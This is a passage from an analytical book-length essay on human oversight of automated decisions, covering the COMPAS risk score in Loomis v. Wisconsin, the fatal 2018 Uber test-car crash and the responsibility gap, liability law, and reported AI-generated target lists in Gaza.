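Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, for three reasons. He could not check its accuracy because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret. The score reflected what similar offenders had done, so his sentence was not individualized. The score also took his gender into account.

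### Considering a score without relying on it

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three claims. On accuracy, it said Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as his number of arrests (twelve). *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that he could not examine how much each answer contributed to his score. If COMPAS gave arrests twice the weight they deserved, confirming the number of arrests would not reveal the mistake.

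The court held that including gender made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often on average, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

The court accepted that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem about individual sentencing, because COMPAS can identify a high-risk group but not a high-risk individual. But it reasoned that a judge who considers the score along with other evidence has more information about the defendant, so the sentence remains individual. Judges must therefore give other reasons that independently support the sentence. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

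The court also required written warnings telling judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies suggest COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. Judges must also be told that nobody had yet validated COMPAS for Wisconsin's population and that its makers had not designed it for sentencing. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack summed up the position in a separate opinion, writing that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

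These limits are hard to apply. A judge may use the score to help assess whether an offender can be supervised safely outside prison. If the judge decides that the offender cannot, the offender goes to prison, yet the score is not supposed to determine who goes to prison.

The judge in La Crosse sentenced Loomis before the Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote the new warnings, so he had not seen them. The court excused this because he had said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but people are bad at judging what influenced them, as shown by the pilots who remembered signals that never appeared. He also said that the high scores reinforced what he had concluded from Loomis's record. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, so he may have counted the same record twice.

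Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers, and they had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

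### What judges did with risk scores

The ruling assumes that judges who know a score's limits will give it a suitable weight. No field study has tested the Wisconsin warnings, but several have measured how American judges use scores. Most of these studies concern simple checklists that add up points, and some use data more than twenty years old.

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. It was meant to divert the least risky quarter from jail or prison, and judges saw a tick on the cover sheet of anyone who qualified. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off. Those with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. So the score influenced judges, although they diverted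 fewer than half of the people it recommended.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing the change in sentences for eligible offenders with the change for offenders the reform did not cover. The overall imprisonment rate stayed the same because judges became harsher with high-risk defendants as they became more lenient with low-risk ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

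Judges often departed from the score to give young defendants lighter sentences. Youth is one of the best predictors of crime, so young defendants got high risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The reform raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had always followed the score. Some departures are harder to defend. In the courts where the score had the most influence, racial gaps in sentencing grew, partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with black defendants who had the same high score.

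A change in Kentucky law made it possible to separate a risk score from the advice attached to it. Judges there decide by telephone, within minutes, whether an arrested person must pay to leave jail before trial. A court officer tells them whether the person's risk is low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the legislature began recommending release without payment for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring method did not change, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

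*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses more than 130,000 cases to compare defendants who were subject to the recommendation with high-risk defendants, who were not. The recommendation raised the rate of release without payment by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent. The increase was smaller for Black defendants (9.4 points) than for white defendants (17.5 points), mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation.

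Most of these judges already knew the risk levels, so the recommendation gave them little new information. Albright argues that it influenced them by giving them cover. In *Who decides?*, a plain account of the study, McKay (2025) points out that everyone can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. After June 2011, a judge could share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. Some judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set policy.

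Either explanation is a problem for the Wisconsin ruling. Its warnings are about how accurate a score is, but a judge who fears bad press after releasing a "high-risk" offender could understand them all and still follow the score.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial, also in Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a bail score different from COMPAS. In each of 1,891 cases in Dane County, chance determined whether a judge saw the score and its recommendation. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when it was hidden and 75.5 percent when it was visible.

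The Austrian courts lacked these two figures for job-seekers. By the formula given there, the recommendation changed the result in at least 19 percent of the cases in which the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it (5.6 ÷ 30.1). Its influence was real but limited, and the margin of error is wide. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and always following it would have made them worse, mostly by demanding money from people who would have committed no crime. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer trial in Utah to look for ways to improve the same instrument.

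*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, concludes that scores have had at most modest effects on judges and that there is no sign of over-reliance. This supports the Wisconsin court's belief that judges can keep their independence. But the average effect can be modest even if some judges adopt every score, and the same studies give little reason to think that considering a score improves sentences.

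### Three arguments for a human judge

Suppose a new risk score predicted reoffending so well that judges nearly always did worse by departing from it. Some writers argue that a defendant would still be entitled to a human judge.

One argument for a human decision is based on dignity. In *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017), Meg Leta Jones traced how European lawmakers came to see automated processing of personal data as a threat to dignity, while American law tended to welcome computers as fair and objective. Jones was mainly writing history, but the European reasoning can be stated as an argument. The state must treat people as persons and not as objects. Deciding something important about someone purely by processing their data treats them as an object, so a person must make the decision.

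The second premise is doubtful. Speed cameras punish drivers by processing data, yet few drivers feel degraded by them. Human judges can also degrade defendants, as one may by sentencing forty people in a morning without looking up. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) accepts that people can also treat others as numbers, but argues that a fully automated decision differs because it usually takes in no further information about the person. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) draws on a more demanding idea of dignity, in which the decision should follow a "respectful deliberation" that weighs the defendant's particular circumstances, even if he loses. This version is more convincing, though like the weaker view of respect that Crootof and colleagues prefer, it values the human judge for what she does.

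In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), Reuben Binns defends a human role by appealing to individual justice, which requires attention to the facts of each case. An algorithm can only treat a defendant like earlier people with the same recorded features, and there may always be a relevant fact that nobody thought to record. Only human judgment can notice that fact and decide how much it should matter, so a person must be able to depart from the algorithm's output.

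Two men can both have a score of eight even though one of them collected most of his arrests while sleeping rough and has since found a flat and a job. If the program has no question about this, it cannot tell them apart, but a judge can learn it in five minutes.

One could reply that the judge is generalising too. She thinks the flat matters because people with homes tend to get into less trouble. Judges also don't always use the freedom they have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail in which a rule with only two factors best explained the decisions of three-quarters of the participants. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites evidence that a range of experts, including judges, may act much like simple algorithms.

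This reply refutes the claim that human judges avoid generalisation, but not the more modest claim that somebody should be able to consider facts outside a fixed list. A judge whose decisions usually fit a two-factor rule may still make an exception for an unusual defendant. The drawback is inconsistency, because the next judge may give the flat no weight.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue from democratic equality that equal citizens may judge one another only if the roles could be reversed, so that whoever passes sentence is also liable to be sentenced. A machine cannot be sentenced, they argue, so it is the wrong kind of judge even if its sentences are identical to a person's.

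This is the only one of the three arguments that would still apply to a perfect machine. Its weakness is that the possibility of role reversal may mean little in practice. The judge who sentenced Loomis could in theory have faced the same charges, but a judge who has lived comfortably and never known anyone in prison may be no better able than a program to imagine six years there. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that equality depends on a judge's standing, not her imagination. They would then have to explain why a defendant should prefer a harsher sentence from an equal to a fairer one from a machine.

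### Huq's alternative

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considers what people might lose when a machine decides: accuracy, a chance to take part, reasons, and attention to the individual. He thinks none of these losses justifies a general right to a human judge, because human decisions often lack the same things and a machine can sometimes provide them better. For example, a judge's stated reasons may not be her real ones, whereas researchers can run a program thousands of times to see what changes its output. Huq concludes that people should instead have an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

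Evidence about human judges supports Huq's case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research on asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges even though cases were assigned at random. They also describe a 2018 bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which found that judges released defendants with a 75 percent risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. In simulations, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime.

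But some of what looks like human error may be disagreement about the purpose of the decision. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies overstated judges' mistakes, because a judge who gives a nineteen-year-old a lighter sentence may know he is likely to reoffend but think he deserves less punishment. Huq's argument is therefore stronger for bail, which depends mainly on whether someone will return to court and stay out of trouble, than for sentencing, which also depends on what the offender deserves, a question that data on reoffending can't answer.

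In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the people it gives a 30 percent risk go on to reoffend. Calibration is necessary but not enough to make a score useful. If 30 percent of all offenders reoffend, a program that assigns everyone a 30 percent risk is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless because it doesn't show who is more likely to reoffend.

A calibrated score can also wrongly label people high-risk much more often in one group than in another. Suppose there are two groups of 100 offenders, and 50 people reoffend in the first and 30 in the second. In both groups, 70 percent of those labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 20 percent of those labelled low-risk, so the labels mean the same for everyone. These rates are possible only if the program labels 60 people high-risk in the first group and 20 in the second. In the first group, 18 of the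 50 people who don't reoffend are wrongly labelled high-risk, or 36 percent. In the second, 6 of 70 are, or about 9 percent.

Much of the dispute about race and COMPAS concerns a conflict between two kinds of equality. When groups reoffend at different rates, a score that makes mistakes cannot both give its labels the same meaning for each group and have the same error rates for each group. Huq's right is meant to cover discrimination as well as accuracy, so someone has to decide which kind of equality it requires. That is a moral choice, and people can reasonably demand that a person make it and answer for it. But the choice concerns the design of the score, and a judge who sees one defendant at a time is badly placed to make it.

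### Apparent and actual involvement

Defendants cannot easily tell whether a person is really deciding their case. In *Strange Loops* (2019), Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser distinguish whether a person actually has authority over a decision from whether a person appears to. A judge may seem to decide but copy the score, or a process may seem automatic although people are making judgments out of sight.

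When courts use risk scores, a judge can announce a sentence that a program has effectively settled, while the program's score depends on human judgments that the defendant never sees. In Kentucky, for example, a court officer had to decide whether the arrested person had "sufficient means of support", and the answer changed the person's score.

These mismatches matter because people act on what they think is happening. A defendant who believes that the judge decided will argue about the judge's reasons when he needs to challenge the score or the officer's answer. Voters may replace a judge for being harsh but keep the software that made her so. A judge can also benefit from the confusion by telling an appeal court that the score made no difference and telling voters that it recommended the defendant's release.

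The Wisconsin court tried to ensure that judges were actually involved in the decision by requiring them to give reasons independent of the score. This rules out a sentence justified only by a high COMPAS score, but a judge could still start from the score and then look through the file for reasons to support it. A long criminal record will nearly always provide some, and the resulting judgment would read exactly like one in which the score played no part.

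### When would the score have to go?

A judge who simply adopts a score satisfies only the crudest version of the dignity argument, which requires just that a person be present. She fails the version that requires deliberation. She also fails Binns's test, because she never looks for the fact that the program missed. On Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's account, she is the right kind of judge but has not made the judgment herself. Only Huq could accept her decision, and only if the score deserved to be adopted.

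None of the three arguments for a human judge clearly requires courts to exclude a score that the judge actually weighs. She can deliberate respectfully about a man's future with a statistic in front of her, just as she can with a doctor's report. A view of individual justice strict enough to forbid any inference from what other people have done would also forbid her to treat twelve arrests as a bad sign.

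The secrecy of COMPAS is a separate problem. A judge can hardly deliberate about a number if she does not know what produced it, and a defendant cannot explain why he is an exception to a rule that is kept from him. He has the same difficulty as an air passenger who needs reasons to have an effective remedy. On any demanding version of these arguments, Wisconsin should have allowed the score only if its weights were disclosed. If Northpointe refused, courts could have switched to one of the many public checklists. According to Stevenson and Doleac, scores with two inputs have matched the accuracy of COMPAS, so the switch might have lost little accuracy.

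The clearest case for removing the score from Loomis's file comes from Huq, even though he cares least whether a human decides. Nobody had validated COMPAS in Wisconsin, so nobody knew whether a high score indicated the same risk there as elsewhere. Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision would have excluded the score until somebody had checked. The Wisconsin Supreme Court instead allowed it and asked the judge to bear in mind that it was untested, but gave no figure for how much to discount it.

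Even with a validated score, it would be hard to tell whether a judge had considered it or relied on it. If the score predicts better than she does, she has some reason to defer to it, as a doctor might to a diagnostic AI, and an order to consider it without relying on it limits her use of the better evidence. Judges could test for reliance by writing down a provisional sentence before they open the score, then recording any change and the reason for it. Judging first did not make doctors more accurate, but it would have let the Wisconsin Supreme Court compare the sentence Loomis received with one the judge wrote before seeing COMPAS.

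## The fatal Uber test-car crash and who answers for it

The safety driver of an automated car may have two seconds to notice that the car is about to hit someone, while a judge can spend an hour on a risk score before passing sentence. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to prevent such a crash but was looking down, and prosecutors charged only her.

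### What the car detected

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. It was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, just under the speed limit, when its sensors detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
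|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, by turns | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, too late to steer; held back braking for one second |
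| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object that had not moved, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers also had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

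Uber built in the one-second pause because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The pause gave the software time to check and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. An alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. A car at 40 miles per hour covers about 12 feet in that time. By the time the alert sounded, braking within Uber's limit could not prevent the collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make it less severe.

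The Volvo's built-in emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed down a great deal when a British research centre tested it with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

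### What the driver was doing

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. An in-car camera recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for nearly 11 minutes, or 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five, while the car covered more than 300 feet. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

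Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet where drivers recorded problems, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), her lawyers later said that she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, a tool that Uber gave its employees helped distract her, though Uber's rules banned phone use at the wheel. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone distracted her. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these accounts.

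### What Uber had decided

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car. One watched the road and the other noted the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one driver, who occasionally had to look away from the road to enter notes on a tablet. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) reports that some employees heard the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, which Uber denies.

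Uber filmed its drivers but rarely watched the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever checked a recording of Vasquez, who had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and had earned a performance award.

The cases of two drivers whom Uber fired suggest how hard it was to keep the rule against touching phones. Adam Caplinger took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone in the car and reported himself. The video showed that he had also kept typing after the car moved off, which he did not remember doing. Flavio Beltran photographed a plane's vapour trail, though he had designed the office poster warning drivers not to touch their phones. Both told Wired that they would not have done it with a second person in the car.

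Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain about poorly trained drivers and frequent damage to cars. He urged them to put a second person back in each car and to shrink the fleet.

After the crash, Uber brought back the second person. It also installed a camera that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and abolished the one-second pause. When it resumed testing nine months later, its cars drove at no more than 25 miles per hour. The need for a second person could be seen without hindsight, since Miller had asked for one before the crash and Uber had used one until a few months before it.

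### One person charged

The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. The county attorney there, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, so it is impossible to tell whether she thought Uber had taken reasonable care or only that no criminal offence fitted what it had done. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

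Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. A court can reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour if she completes the probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car.

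The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green finds this ranking inexplicable, because the NTSB explains in the same report that drivers inevitably lose vigilance after dozens of uneventful trips. The ranking is easier to defend if "probable cause" means the last thing that went wrong. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

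### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system and the company behind it. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little control over the system, and the technology's reputation is preserved.

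One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, and the reading they had to infer it from was misleading. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish does not think operators always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced them to the software, so there was no early rush to judge the technicians.

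Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Elish wrote before the NTSB published its full findings, which make Vasquez a harder case than the reactor operators. Nobody gave her misleading information. The road was lit, nothing blocked her view, and the brake pedal worked. She did not control the software, but for several seconds she could have stopped the car from hitting Herzberg.

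A defender of Vasquez can reply that Uber gave her a job that people do badly. The NTSB blames "automation complacency", a decline in monitoring that sets in when a system rarely fails and gets worse as the system improves. It leads to errors of omission, in the terms used for Skitka's students. Complacency excuses a good deal of wandering attention, but it is a much weaker excuse for a driver who puts a phone within view before setting off and plays a television show on it. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, nevertheless thought that 73 successful trips explained even this.

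If Uber had put somebody else in the seat, that driver might well have been watching the road at that moment, so Vasquez's conduct made a difference. But replacing her would not have made the programme safe, because Uber had already caught 18 other drivers with their phones, even though it hardly checked. Vasquez can be at fault for failing Herzberg without reducing Uber's fault for letting Herzberg's life depend on one bored employee.

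Suppose Vasquez had instead looked down for five seconds to record a stopped school bus on the tablet, as her job required. The car would have behaved the same way and Herzberg would still have died. Prosecuting Vasquez in that case would fit Elish's description completely. In the real case, it was reasonable to blame Vasquez, and the description fits only in that prosecutors charged nobody else.

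### The responsibility gap

Elish's worry is that blame falls on the wrong person. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different one in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is that there may be no right person. His argument concerns machines that learn, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
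2. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or controlled.
3. Some of this behaviour causes harm for which it seems that somebody ought to be responsible.

Therefore, for some harms, nobody meets the conditions of responsibility. Society must then either stop using such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do.

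The Tempe crash is a poor example of this gap. People at Uber chose to have the software discard the tracking history, ignore pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks and suppress automatic braking, and they chose to rely on one driver. They could have foreseen that such a car would sometimes fail to stop for a pedestrian, even if no engineer could have predicted that the software would label Herzberg a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle.

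A better example would be a car that had passed thorough tests, with an attentive driver and every safety system switched on. After ten million safe miles, it swerves into a cyclist because of a pattern of shadows it had never encountered, and the driver has a third of a second to react. The second premise is plausible here, but the first is more doubtful, because people are often responsible for risks whose exact outcome they cannot predict, as when someone fires a gun into a wood without knowing whom the bullet will hit. If the company knew that its tests could not rule out a fatal mistake, it knowingly took a risk with other people's lives, though perhaps a justified one.

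### Four gaps and one overseer

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci object that this debate is too narrow because responsibility involves more than blame. They distinguish four gaps, and putting a person in the driver's seat affects each differently.

A culpability gap exists when a harm seems to call for blame or punishment but nobody deserves it. An overseer closes this gap if she was at fault, as Vasquez was. If she had no fair chance to prevent the harm, charging her only hides the gap by making it look as though the guilty person has been found. A guilty overseer can also distract from other people's guilt, since the public may lose interest in a company's decisions once a court has convicted its employee.

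A gap in moral accountability exists when the people involved cannot explain to others what happened and why. Having a human overseer usually does not close this gap. Vasquez could say what she had seen, but she could not have told Herzberg's family why the car did not brake. Investigators took 20 months to explain that, and they needed data that only Uber held.

Citizens face a gap in public accountability when they cannot get such an explanation from the authorities, and a human overseer can make this gap worse. An Arizona order requires companies that test cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing that the car can reach a reasonably safe state if its driving system fails. The NTSB notes that Uber submitted no such statement, because it kept an operator in the car. A statement might not have meant much, since the state had no process for checking it, but the operator's presence meant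 that Uber did not have to confirm that its car could reach a safe state on its own.

The last is a gap in active responsibility, in which the people who design and run a system lack the awareness, motivation or ability to prevent harm. Of the four, it matters most for Tempe because it arises before anyone is hurt. Having an overseer can widen the gap by giving everyone else a reason to worry less. Engineers can hold back the brakes because the driver will take over, and a manager can tolerate the software's blind spots because the driver has learned to look out for pedestrians. These decisions seem safer than they are when the people making them don't ask how often the driver is watching.

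Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control, a standard from the debate on autonomous weapons, as the remedy for all four gaps. Other philosophers doubt that the gaps need such a remedy.

### Do the gaps exist, and do they matter?

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that a military commander can be responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon even if she could not predict whom it would kill, because those deaths depended on her order to send it. By the same reasoning, the managers who put the car on a public road at night with one driver share responsibility for Herzberg's death. This answers Matthias well where somebody knowingly accepted a risk, but less well where many people each made a small, defensible choice. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees, and the engineer who programmed the one-second pause may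 have assumed that two people would be in the car.

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), points out that people hold one another responsible in several ways. We can demand reasons from someone, expect them to make amends or think less of their character, and one of these responses is often appropriate when another is not. An engineer who took every reasonable precaution may not deserve punishment, but we can still expect her to explain the design and correct it. Tigard usefully corrects the idea that there is no responsibility without guilt. He does not show that anyone will actually give the explanation, however, and no criminal court asked Uber for one after Polk's letter.

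In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs questions whether a responsibility gap would be a problem even if it existed. A falling branch can kill someone without anybody being to blame, and most people regard that as a misfortune rather than a moral puzzle. If automated cars killed far fewer people than human drivers do, it might be worth accepting a few deaths for which nobody is to blame.

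The comparison with a falling branch is fair up to a point, but a company runs test cars to make money. It chooses how many cars to run and how many people to put in them, and it will tend to take more risks if someone else bears the cost. The victim's family also needs money whether or not anyone deserves blame. A rule that makes the company pay can deal with both problems even if philosophers never agree on who was at fault.

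### Making the company pay

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, Fortune (2019) reported, so no court ruled on what the company owed them. A jury in Florida has since considered a similar question about Tesla. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend.

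Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, since he had also kept his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned him 67 percent of the fault and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla said it would appeal, then asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict. She refused in February 2026.

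The verdict shows that a court can find a driver seriously at fault while also holding the manufacturer liable. It would have been natural to divide responsibility for the Tempe crash in the same way. But the more fault a jury assigns to the driver, the less compensation the company pays. This gives a manufacturer a reason to keep a person at the wheel and, after a crash, to stress how careless that person was.

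The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, largely removes that reason. It treats software as a product and holds the manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect, even without proof of fault. A third person's part in causing the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a pedestrian's injuries cost €900,000 and an inattentive driver was two-thirds to blame, the manufacturer would owe €300,000 under the Florida approach. Under the directive, the pedestrian can claim the full €900,000 from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover some of it from the driver.

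The pedestrian would still have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A company could argue that its car was safe as long as the driver paid attention. But the directive takes foreseeable use into account, and a company that had caught 18 drivers with their phones would struggle to argue that inattention was unforeseeable. Bauer notes that the directive also provides for disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume causation in some cases, which matters when only the company has the data. A firm in Uber's position might also argue that a prototype on trial had not yet been placed on the market or put into service.

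The directive does much less for most of the people overseers are supposed to protect. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. The electrician who was wrongly refused a loan could not claim under it, and neither could a driver blocked by Uber's fraud software. The directive also applies to those who make or supply a product, not to a bank that merely uses one.

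A second European law, the AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped some of these people. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but they could have obtained evidence about high-risk systems more easily, and courts could have presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission dropped the proposal in February 2025, and according to Bauer nothing is due to replace it.

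The loss of the proposal may matter less than it seems. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) write in *Humanwashing* that it excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to claim a "human in the loop". The exclusion described in the preamble was somewhat narrower, applying to cases in which the software only gave advice and a person then acted on it. The proposal would have covered a car that drove itself, but might not have covered a bank whose clerk confirmed each refusal. The law would then have rewarded the kind of token review that Article 22 of the GDPR already encourages.

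## AI-generated target lists and meaningful human control

Israeli intelligence officers reportedly approved the killing of people in Gaza whom a computer system called Lavender had marked as militants. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, revealed the system in April 2024, six months into the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Its article, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets.

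### What the officers described

By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas's military wing and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same characteristics. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target, and at its peak the list of potential targets had about 37,000 names.

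The officers said that in earlier wars the military bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a long process of confirming each one's identity. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing this way, which meant far more people than its staff could check by hand. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged that it had marked 90 percent of them correctly. From then on, officers could adopt the list without looking at the intelligence behind it.

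For alleged junior militants, the only remaining identity check was for an officer to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A senior officer, "B.", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Someone still had to consider how many civilians the strike might kill, but two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

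This check almost never rejects a real militant and sometimes catches a mistake, so it would pass the break-even rule for doctors. But passing that rule shows only that a check is better than no check. This one could not catch a man marked in error, and B. said most errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

An error rate of 10 percent on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people marked by mistake. Allowing only for sampling error, a sample of 300 puts the true accuracy between about 87 and 93 percent. There is a larger doubt about what the staff were counting, because Abraham describes the figure once as affiliation with Hamas and once as membership of its military wing, and Hamas also ran Gaza's police and civil defence. B. added that officers lowered the required score on days when they ran short of targets, and that at times a broader definition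 of "Hamas operative" brought in police and civil defence workers. A sample taken at one threshold can't show how often the system was wrong at a lower one. No one outside the military knows how many of the people on the list it attacked.

### What the military says

In a statement last updated in October 2026, Israel's military (IDF, 2024) calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises intelligence its analysts already have. The IDF says inclusion in the database is not enough to make someone a target. By its account, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians from that attack.

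The statement sets out the rules but gives no figures for how many names analysts rejected or how long they took. Austria's employment service also relied on rules as evidence when it pointed to its advisers' guidelines.

In an April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. This is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", though the lecturer insisted that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The IDF may have stopped using the tool by April 2024, or it may see a difference between predicting who is a militant and cross-referencing intelligence about militants.

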